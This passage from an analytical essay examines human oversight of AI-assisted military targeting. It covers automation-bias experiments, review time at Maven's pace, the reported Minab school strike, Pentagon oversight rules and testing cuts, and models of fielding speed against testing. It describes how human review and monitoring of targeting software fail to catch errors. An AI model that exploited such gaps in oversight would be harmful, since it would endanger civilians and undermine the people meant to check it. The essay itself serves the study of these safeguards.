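| Sees only the program's image, for 20 seconds | 5 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 9.6% |
| Has a second source and an hour | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 2.3% |
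| Has a second source and an hour, but distrusts the program | 90 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 2.2% |

The distrustful reviewer approves few wrong targets but throws away half the right ones. In missile defence, those would be incoming missiles.

Stadelmann and colleagues name similar conditions for useful oversight. Meeting only one of them achieves little. Extra time hardly helps an officer who has only the program's own evidence. If a database wrongly lists a school as a barracks, he will find "barracks" however long he spends on the entry. Independent evidence hardly helps either if he has only 20 seconds per name, as some sources described for Lavender. Incentives also matter, because an officer who has to justify each refusal in writing but can approve with one click will probably approve more often.

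Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, warns that people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, and he cites an argument that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable. If a program is wrong in a share e of cases and the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, the share that gets through is

e × (1 − c)

If the program is wrong in 10% of cases (e) and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors (c), 2% of cases end in an error. If an update reduces e to 4% but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% of the errors, the figure rises to 2.8%. But once the program is wrong in fewer than 2% of cases, fewer cases end in an error than before the update, even if the reviewer catches nothing.

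### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

1. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, and practised on five images.
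2. In each of ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
3. In most rounds, they then got advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.
4. They could keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that moderate knowledge makes people rely on AI more, but Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, so other differences between the groups may explain the result. The rates also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

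In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. The advice was right in about half of those trials. When it was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

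The adjustment for practice scores matters because the cadets got 77% of the practice images right, while the civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the remaining gap, but say they can't prove it. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to how often civilians switched. Relying more on a better-tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

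Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output when it deserves trust. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 cadet trials is close to the 524 expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch.

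Algorithm aversion can kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

The cadets are the closest this research comes to serving officers. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers. A longer test would also help. Participants had ten rounds with an adviser that was wrong half the time, whereas an analyst may spend months using a program that is right 95% of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate.

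### When review lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

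| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but adding a person to an AI system that was better than the person alone usually made the results worse. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

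In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

A short calculation supports this. If the AI is right with probability a, the person with probability h, and their errors are unrelated, then in cases where exactly one of them is right, it is the person with probability

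h(1 − a) / (h(1 − a) + a(1 − h))

When a person and the software disagree about a hotel review, the person is right 31% of the time, so someone who always overruled the software would usually be wrong. For the birds, the person is right in 61% of disagreements. With the accuracy figures quoted earlier for Maven (60%) and people (84%), the share is 78%. If Maven's accuracy rose to 95% and people stayed at 84%, it would fall to 22%.

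The results mean that a force can't assume that a reviewer adds safety, and should measure the software alone, the reviewer alone and both together. They don't mean that armed forces should remove the reviewer once software becomes more accurate than analysts, because the calculation assumes that the analyst's errors are independent of the software's and that all errors are equally harmful. An analyst who has just heard by radio that refugees are sheltering in a building should overrule the software, even if it is usually better at reading images.

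### A thousand targets in a day

Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They also cite a claim that Maven has since made it possible to process 5,000 targets in a day. The average time available for each target is

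reviewers × hours worked by each / number of targets

| Pace | One reviewer without a break | 20 reviewers without a break | 20 reviewers in three eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4 minutes | 84 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in a day | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

If two people had to check each target independently, every figure would halve.

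A targeting cell could realistically have 20 people. Kahn and colleagues write that, before 2026, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. At 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people working around the clock could spend 48 staff hours on each target. Much of that work was probably sorting and passing on information, which software can do well, but some of those people may also have noticed mistakes.

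The averages don't show how long anyone looked at a target in Iran, because the number of reviewers isn't public and staff had probably prepared files on many fixed sites long before the war. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, says preparing target lists took staff hours in earlier conflicts and Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

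A force can also calculate how many targets it can review from the time a proper check takes. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to find a recent image and look for signs of civilians, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts. If Central Command had only 20 such analysts, each working one shift a day, it could properly check 320 targets a day.

### The strike on the school in Minab

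On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

The Pentagon has published no finding about whether AI contributed to the attack, because it has not released the full report of its investigation. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), citing two American officials, said that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack. Lawmakers said a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the full report in April, but Central Command held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026)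 reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime.

The other known details come from officials who spoke anonymously, mostly to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls separated the two by 2017, and some analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which the department had cut, reviewed the site before the attack.

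The officials also blamed overreliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Other accounts put more of the blame on people. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab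 was a fixed site it already knew about. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

The accounts agree that the original error was in a database that people maintained, and none of this shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. The accounts differ on the review. If staff assumed that a site was fine because Maven had not flagged it, they made what psychologists call an error of omission, which is failing to act because no alarm sounded. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors because it tested only whether people followed wrong advice. If staff dismissed correct alerts, they made the opposite mistake. Staff may have made both mistakes, since the alerts could have come from one program and the expected warnings from another.

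More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to check sources outside the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a few minutes with an independent source could have been enough to identify it.

### Teaching soldiers what 59% means

In their War on the Rocks article about the drone that rates three men 59% likely to be hostile, Eichler and Thompson propose teaching soldiers basic statistics and psychology. They argue that an operator who doesn't understand a recommendation will usually either defer to the computer or dismiss the recommendation. They also want units to have "application translators", soldiers trained in computer science and statistics who would explain the software, much as a mechanic answers a pilot's questions about an aircraft.

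The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The cadets' results are consistent with it, but the curve in the nine-country survey suggests that a short course could make complete beginners rely on AI more. Stadelmann and colleagues also warn that training may cause overconfidence. An army could test this cheaply by giving the course to a randomly chosen half of a group of soldiers and then showing each soldier one wrong recommendation. If the course reduced the share who followed the wrong recommendation from 18% to 8%, about 180 soldiers in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

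Teaching reviewers might not be enough when they are under pressure. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes research at Wharton in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring its own users for such effects. A former senior official told the outlet that demand for new targets grows as a war goes on.

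### Checking some outputs properly

Stadelmann and colleagues accept that people can't repeat everything a machine does. They recommend concentrating on anomalies, cases near the limits of what the system can handle, and irreversible decisions. The last criterion doesn't narrow down a list of air strikes, because every strike is irreversible.

The benefit of selective checking depends on how well the targets are selected. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and 20 reviewers have 480 hours between them. If they spend about 29 minutes on each target, assume they catch 40% of the errors, or 20. They could instead spend four hours on each of 100 selected targets and about five minutes on each of the rest. Assume the long check catches 80% of errors and the short one 10%. If the selected targets include 30 of the 50 errors, the reviewers catch 26. If they include only five, the average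 for a random selection, the reviewers catch eight or nine. Under these assumptions, selective checking catches more errors only if the selected targets include more than about 43% of them.

A low confidence score would be a poor way to select targets like the school in Minab for review, because nothing in the database entry was uncertain. The age of the evidence would have worked better. According to NDTV, The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images. A rule could hold back any target without an image from the past year until somebody enters the date of a new one. A reviewer in a hurry can dismiss an alert, but would have to at least enter a date to get past this rule.

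After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. According to a source cited by Zee News, the tool has already found some anomalies. As with any detector, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the targets the tool did not flag.

### Training a team with its own system

Stadelmann and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is the co-learning lab, a training ground where soldiers and an AI system practise together. In their example, a sergeant leads a mission to rescue a missing soldier and has seconds to decide whether the person in front of her is that soldier. She has learned from earlier exercises when the system tends to be overconfident. Engineers have used recordings of those exercises to adjust the system so that it first shows her what she is likely to overlook.

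Training people to work with the system is ordinary good practice, since they need to see it fail before they can recognise its failures. Adjusting the system to each team is riskier, because each team's version would need its own testing. A system adjusted to please its user could also learn to agree with her, which would make it less useful as an independent check.

Stadelmann and colleagues, who call their framework speculative, imagine a system that shuts itself down permanently if its team ignores it too often, which would make soldiers more likely to follow its ethical advice. This shutdown feature would be a mistake because it would punish soldiers for refusing the advice, and the purpose of review is to let them refuse.

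### GUARD and its evidence

Stadelmann and colleagues summarise their advice in five principles with the acronym GUARD. They did not test the principles, and they leave the exact thresholds and procedures to later research. The experiments described above are relevant to two of the principles.

| Principle | What a unit would do | Related experimental results |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Name who may deploy, change, pause or override the system | None of those above |
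| Uphold human dignity | Write one sentence of human reasons for each grave decision, and keep the option to delay | None of those above |
| Anticipate error | Teach the basics of machine learning, show the system's uncertainty and ask whether conditions have changed | Cadets did better than civilians, for reasons not yet clear. Showing confidence made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis |
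| Retain human agency | Require a cross-check, an alternative explanation or a second reviewer for the gravest outputs, and create co-learning labs | Three experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance, with inconclusive results |
| Document accountability | Record the output, the reasons for the decision and any missing information or time pressure | None of those above |

The result on confidence is a problem for the "anticipate error" principle, and Vaccaro and colleagues found the same result for explanations of the AI's output. But these results are averages over many tasks, and a team can still use confidence scores in a fixed procedure, such as sending every output that scores below 90% to a second analyst.

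Some of the principles take little time to follow. Writing a one-sentence reason for each of 1,000 targets would take about 17 hours, at a minute each. Officers in a hurry might paste the same sentence every time, so somebody would have to read a sample of the reasons.

A unit could test its review process by planting errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, sometimes showing them a fictional weapon in a real bag. In an exercise, testers could add 50 schools, clinics and empty buildings to a list of proposed targets and count how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers rejected 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. The testers should also count how many genuine targets the reviewers reject, and repeat the exercise at the pace the unit expects in war.

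## Do armed forces follow these guidelines, and should speed come first?

Armed forces have written much of this advice into their rules, but the public evidence, most of it American, suggests that they follow it unevenly. In 2026 US government auditors found that the Pentagon had left nearly half of its planned work on responsible AI unfinished and had cut most of the posts in its independent weapons-testing office. The Pentagon's leaders argue that moving slowly also leads to deaths. They are right about some systems, mainly those that protect people from frequent attacks and whose faults soldiers would soon notice.

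### Which rules are binding?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds everyone in the department who develops or fields an autonomous weapon, defined as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Under the January 2023 version, senior officials must approve most such weapons before development starts and again before fielding. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions and, after any later change, check that its safety features still work. The weapon must also keep each attack within a set time and area, and stop or get further input from its operator if it can't. A runtime monitor can enforce such a limit.

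The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from missiles. Software that only recommends targets to people, such as Maven, doesn't need the review either because it is not a weapon, and this is a larger gap. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap, but would update the definitions instead of replacing them.

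Other documents have less force or a narrower scope.

| Document | Who has to follow it | What it asks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Pentagon staff who plan operational tests | Realistic tests of systems that contain AI | The office that issued it has lost most of its posts |
| US Responsible AI tenets (2021) | Nobody strictly | Oversight, verification and monitoring | They come from a memo, not a formal instruction |
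| UK JSP 936 (2024) | The Ministry of Defence | Named senior officers, and evidence of safety throughout a system's life | The ministry checks its own compliance |
| NATO principles (2021) | Member states, as a political commitment | Well-defined uses, with testing for those uses | NATO can't enforce them |
| Civil aviation standards for machine learning | Makers of civil aircraft, once regulators adopt them | A stated operating envelope and controlled training data | They don't bind air forces |

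None of the military documents sets a maximum error rate for a targeting system. They also include little about hybrids, apart from limits like those in Directive 3000.09. Their advice most closely matches the guidelines on realistic testing.

The aviation standards go furthest into engineering detail. For ordinary flight software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do that for the millions of parameters in a neural network. The European aviation regulator, EASA, developed an alternative called learning assurance. The developer must describe the conditions in which the component will work, show that the training data cover them, keep the test data separate, and check that the model still behaves the same way once it runs on the aircraft's computer. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard since 2019, and EASA published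 its first detailed proposals for consultation in November 2025. An air force could adopt the same process voluntarily.

Some newer American rules are strict. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must also record which models and versions they used, so that investigators can trace a fault to them.

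### Six tenets and ten projects

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its deputy secretary turned them into six tenets the next year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recounts how a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. By April 2026, 29 of them were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts. A council meant to help the armed services solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

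GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
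| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |

In the last row, the four offices that found no risks may be a greater worry than those that found some, because the guidelines ask offices to identify risks. Some projects were also at an early stage, when officials may not yet have planned the monitoring.

GAO warned against generalising from ten projects, since the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and officials thought the real total was higher. Even if the ten had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share from 7% to 65%. The survey took place between June and August 2025, before the Pentagon adopted its current AI strategy, so it can't show that strategy's effects.

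Some obstacles were practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified systems, and that the Air Force complained that vendors disclosed little about their data and algorithms. In KJZZ's article, the review's director, Alissa Czyz, points out that the tenets come from a memo, which also makes them easy to neglect. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

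### A test office with 45 posts

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year. He also abolished two directorates, one of which dealt with emerging technologies.

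The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Each post now covers nearly four weapon programmes, up from about two, even though the number the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes were removed from oversight because they had finished testing or been cancelled, not because of the cuts.

The gap is widest for programmes on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Its staff warned GAO that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for major programmes.

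GAO found no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, because the cuts removed many of the people who would have found and recorded the fault. Outsiders may also find it harder to check. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of Congress objected that the test office's annual reports had been removed from its website.

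The earlier system had faults too. GAO found in December 2025 that the test policies covering most weapons spending largely left out early involvement of testers, repeated testing and regular feedback from users. If testers join a programme only when the design is finished, serious faults will be found when they are most expensive to repair. Critics of slow procurement make this point, and it is also in the guidelines.

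### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy vendors' newest models within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring.

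The board can't waive statutes, so it can't waive the operational tests that federal law requires before a major weapon programme enters full production. But it appears to have the authority to waive Directive 3000.09, the test manuals and the tenets, because they are all department policy. Congress could limit that authority by putting more of the requirements into law. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committees' bills for fiscal 2026 both included provisions for overseeing and assessing AI models.

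The strategy also affects what officials will try to improve. It requires the Pentagon's AI office to rank projects by speed and impact, and to measure how fast they are deployed and how much people use them. It doesn't require the office to measure errors. A measure of "mission impact" could include errors, but a targeting cell could also report the number of targets it processed, which would rise if reviewers spent less time on each.

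In June the president gave testing more weight. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to test and verify it rigorously. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and until 3 October to submit standard test methods. After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI, much as Cummings had recommended, if Congress funds it.

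Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a decisive shift from prioritising governance to prioritising adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses it of supporting constitutional rights and privacy in words only. The memorandum's weakness on testing is that some of its demands are hard to check. For example, it requires all adopted AI to be designed to be "robust", which includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. Nobody can list all those conditions, so no test can show that a system meets this requirement in general. Testers could more easily check a requirement that a system recognise certain unfamiliar conditions and hand over to a person.

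### Why delay can kill

Hegseth summarised his policy in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Under this policy, a force should accept more faults in new equipment if its soldiers would be in greater danger without it.

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, is a good example of how delay can lead to deaths. In 1995 its designers were already studying when pilots pull up, but it entered service only in late 2014. By Lockheed's count, it then saved 13 pilots in about 12 years. At that rate, fielding it ten years earlier would have saved about 11 more.

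A new system can also be worth fielding even if it makes mistakes, because the people and software it replaces make them too. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner that their combat system had correctly identified. If a learned system would make half as many such mistakes as a crew, every month of further testing leaves people exposed to the crew's higher error rate.

Rapid progress in AI strengthens this argument. If each year's best model makes half as many errors at some task as the previous year's, a force that takes two years to approve a model will be using one that makes four times as many errors as the newest. The long approval process would protect soldiers from untested faults, but it would also leave them with a tool that has more known faults.

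Real use also reveals faults that tests miss. After the HX-2 drone performed poorly in Ukraine, for example, its makers could work on the technical problems. Opponents are also learning from real use, and the White House memorandum describes them as using AI with little regard for human oversight. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, software wrote attack plans far faster than staff did. An army that plans at the staff's pace may lose soldiers to an enemy with such software, even if some of the enemy's plans are bad.

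### What fast fielding can't teach

The Auto GCAS figure is probably too high, because an earlier version might have made more false recoveries, which lead pilots to switch the system off. Testing also took up only part of the 19 years.

By using a system, a force learns only about the errors that somebody notices. When an attack drone misses a tank, the operator usually knows within seconds. But when a targeting tool picks the wrong house, the explosion looks the same as a successful strike, and the force learns of the mistake only if someone investigates who was inside. Early use is therefore instructive only if monitoring continues, and the three officials didn't know whether it would. Shadow mode would reveal many of the same errors at less risk.

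Progress in models is a better reason to run fast regression tests, like those described earlier, than to skip testing. Releasing an update to every unit at once also adds unnecessary risk. If 5% of units received it a week before the rest, a fault that appeared in that week would affect only those units.

An opponent's progress makes a working system more valuable, but it can also make faults more dangerous, because a capable enemy will look for the conditions in which a detector fails and attack in them. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. He is mostly right about testing, since commanders and engineers have the same reasons for wanting to know when a detector fails. Responsibility and effectiveness can still conflict over timing, when a test that would improve the system also keeps it from soldiers who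 need it now.

### Comparing the two losses

Suppose a force can field a system now or test it for T months first. Let q be the probability that the system is bad, meaning that it does more harm than whatever it replaces. A good system saves b lives a month. A bad one costs h extra lives a month for D months, until someone notices and withdraws it. The test would catch a share c of bad systems. Then

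expected loss from waiting = T × (1 − q) × b

expected loss from skipping the test = q × c × h × D

The first is the number of lives a good system would have saved if it had been in use during the test. The second is the number of deaths a bad system would cause that the test would prevent. The following examples use invented figures, with a 30% chance that the system is bad and a test that catches 90% of bad systems.

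| System | T (months) | b | h | D (months) | Loss from waiting | Loss from skipping the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence for a ship under frequent attack | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16.8 | 0.5 |
| The same ship in peacetime | 6 | 0.08 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Targeting tool whose mistakes come to light after six months | 3 | 2 | 50 | 6 | 4.2 | 81 |
| The same tool, with every strike investigated within a week | 3 | 2 | 50 | 0.25 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

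The ship under attack should get its software at once unless the chance that the software is bad exceeds 93%. In peacetime the same software has few missiles to stop but could still shoot down an airliner, so the navy should finish the test. If investigations are slow, the force should test the targeting tool first unless the chance that the tool is bad is below about 2%. If investigations are fast, the choice is close, and it changes if that chance rises from 30% to 35%.

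The last two rows differ only in how soon somebody notices a bad system. Better monitoring can therefore strengthen the case for early fielding more than a modest improvement in the software can. A force that wants to field systems early should hire investigators and keep logs before it shortens its tests.

The force can also run a shorter test. Suppose two weeks of testing catches 60% of bad targeting tools, because the worst faults usually appear first. The next table adds the lives lost during the wait to those lost to bad tools that the test misses.

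| Test | Total expected loss if mistakes come to light within a week | Total if they come to light after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 90 |
| Two weeks | 2.2 | 37 |
| Three months | 4.6 | 13 |

The full test is clearly best when monitoring is poor, but when monitoring is good, the short test is best and the full test is worse than no test. This is a good argument against setting a single deadline for all systems, whether 30 days or two years.

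Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 comes closer to this reasoning than his January strategy does. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The armed services must accept one another's test results and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates new risk. These rules suit weapons that defend soldiers against frequent drone attacks. They would suit a targeting tool less well, because its mistakes mostly kill people outside the force and take longer to discover.

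Nobody knows these quantities precisely. Testing is the main way to estimate q, so a force that skips every test can't make the comparison properly. The values of b and h are even harder to estimate, because they depend on a war that may not have started. Someone who believes that faster AI could decide a war with China can make b enormous, and someone who points to the false AI-assisted report that almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship can make h just as large. A planner can justify either decision by including only one of these disasters, so the calculation should include both, with a stated probability for each.

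The formulas also give every life equal weight, whether or not the person agreed to the risk. A ship's crew may accept untested software that protects them, but nobody asks the families who live near a target. The law still requires commanders to take feasible precautions, so they can't skip a check just because expected losses are slightly lower without it. A commander with seconds to stop a missile may have no time for further checks, but an army preparing a targeting tool for a campaign can almost always find two weeks to test it on stored images of schools and hospitals.
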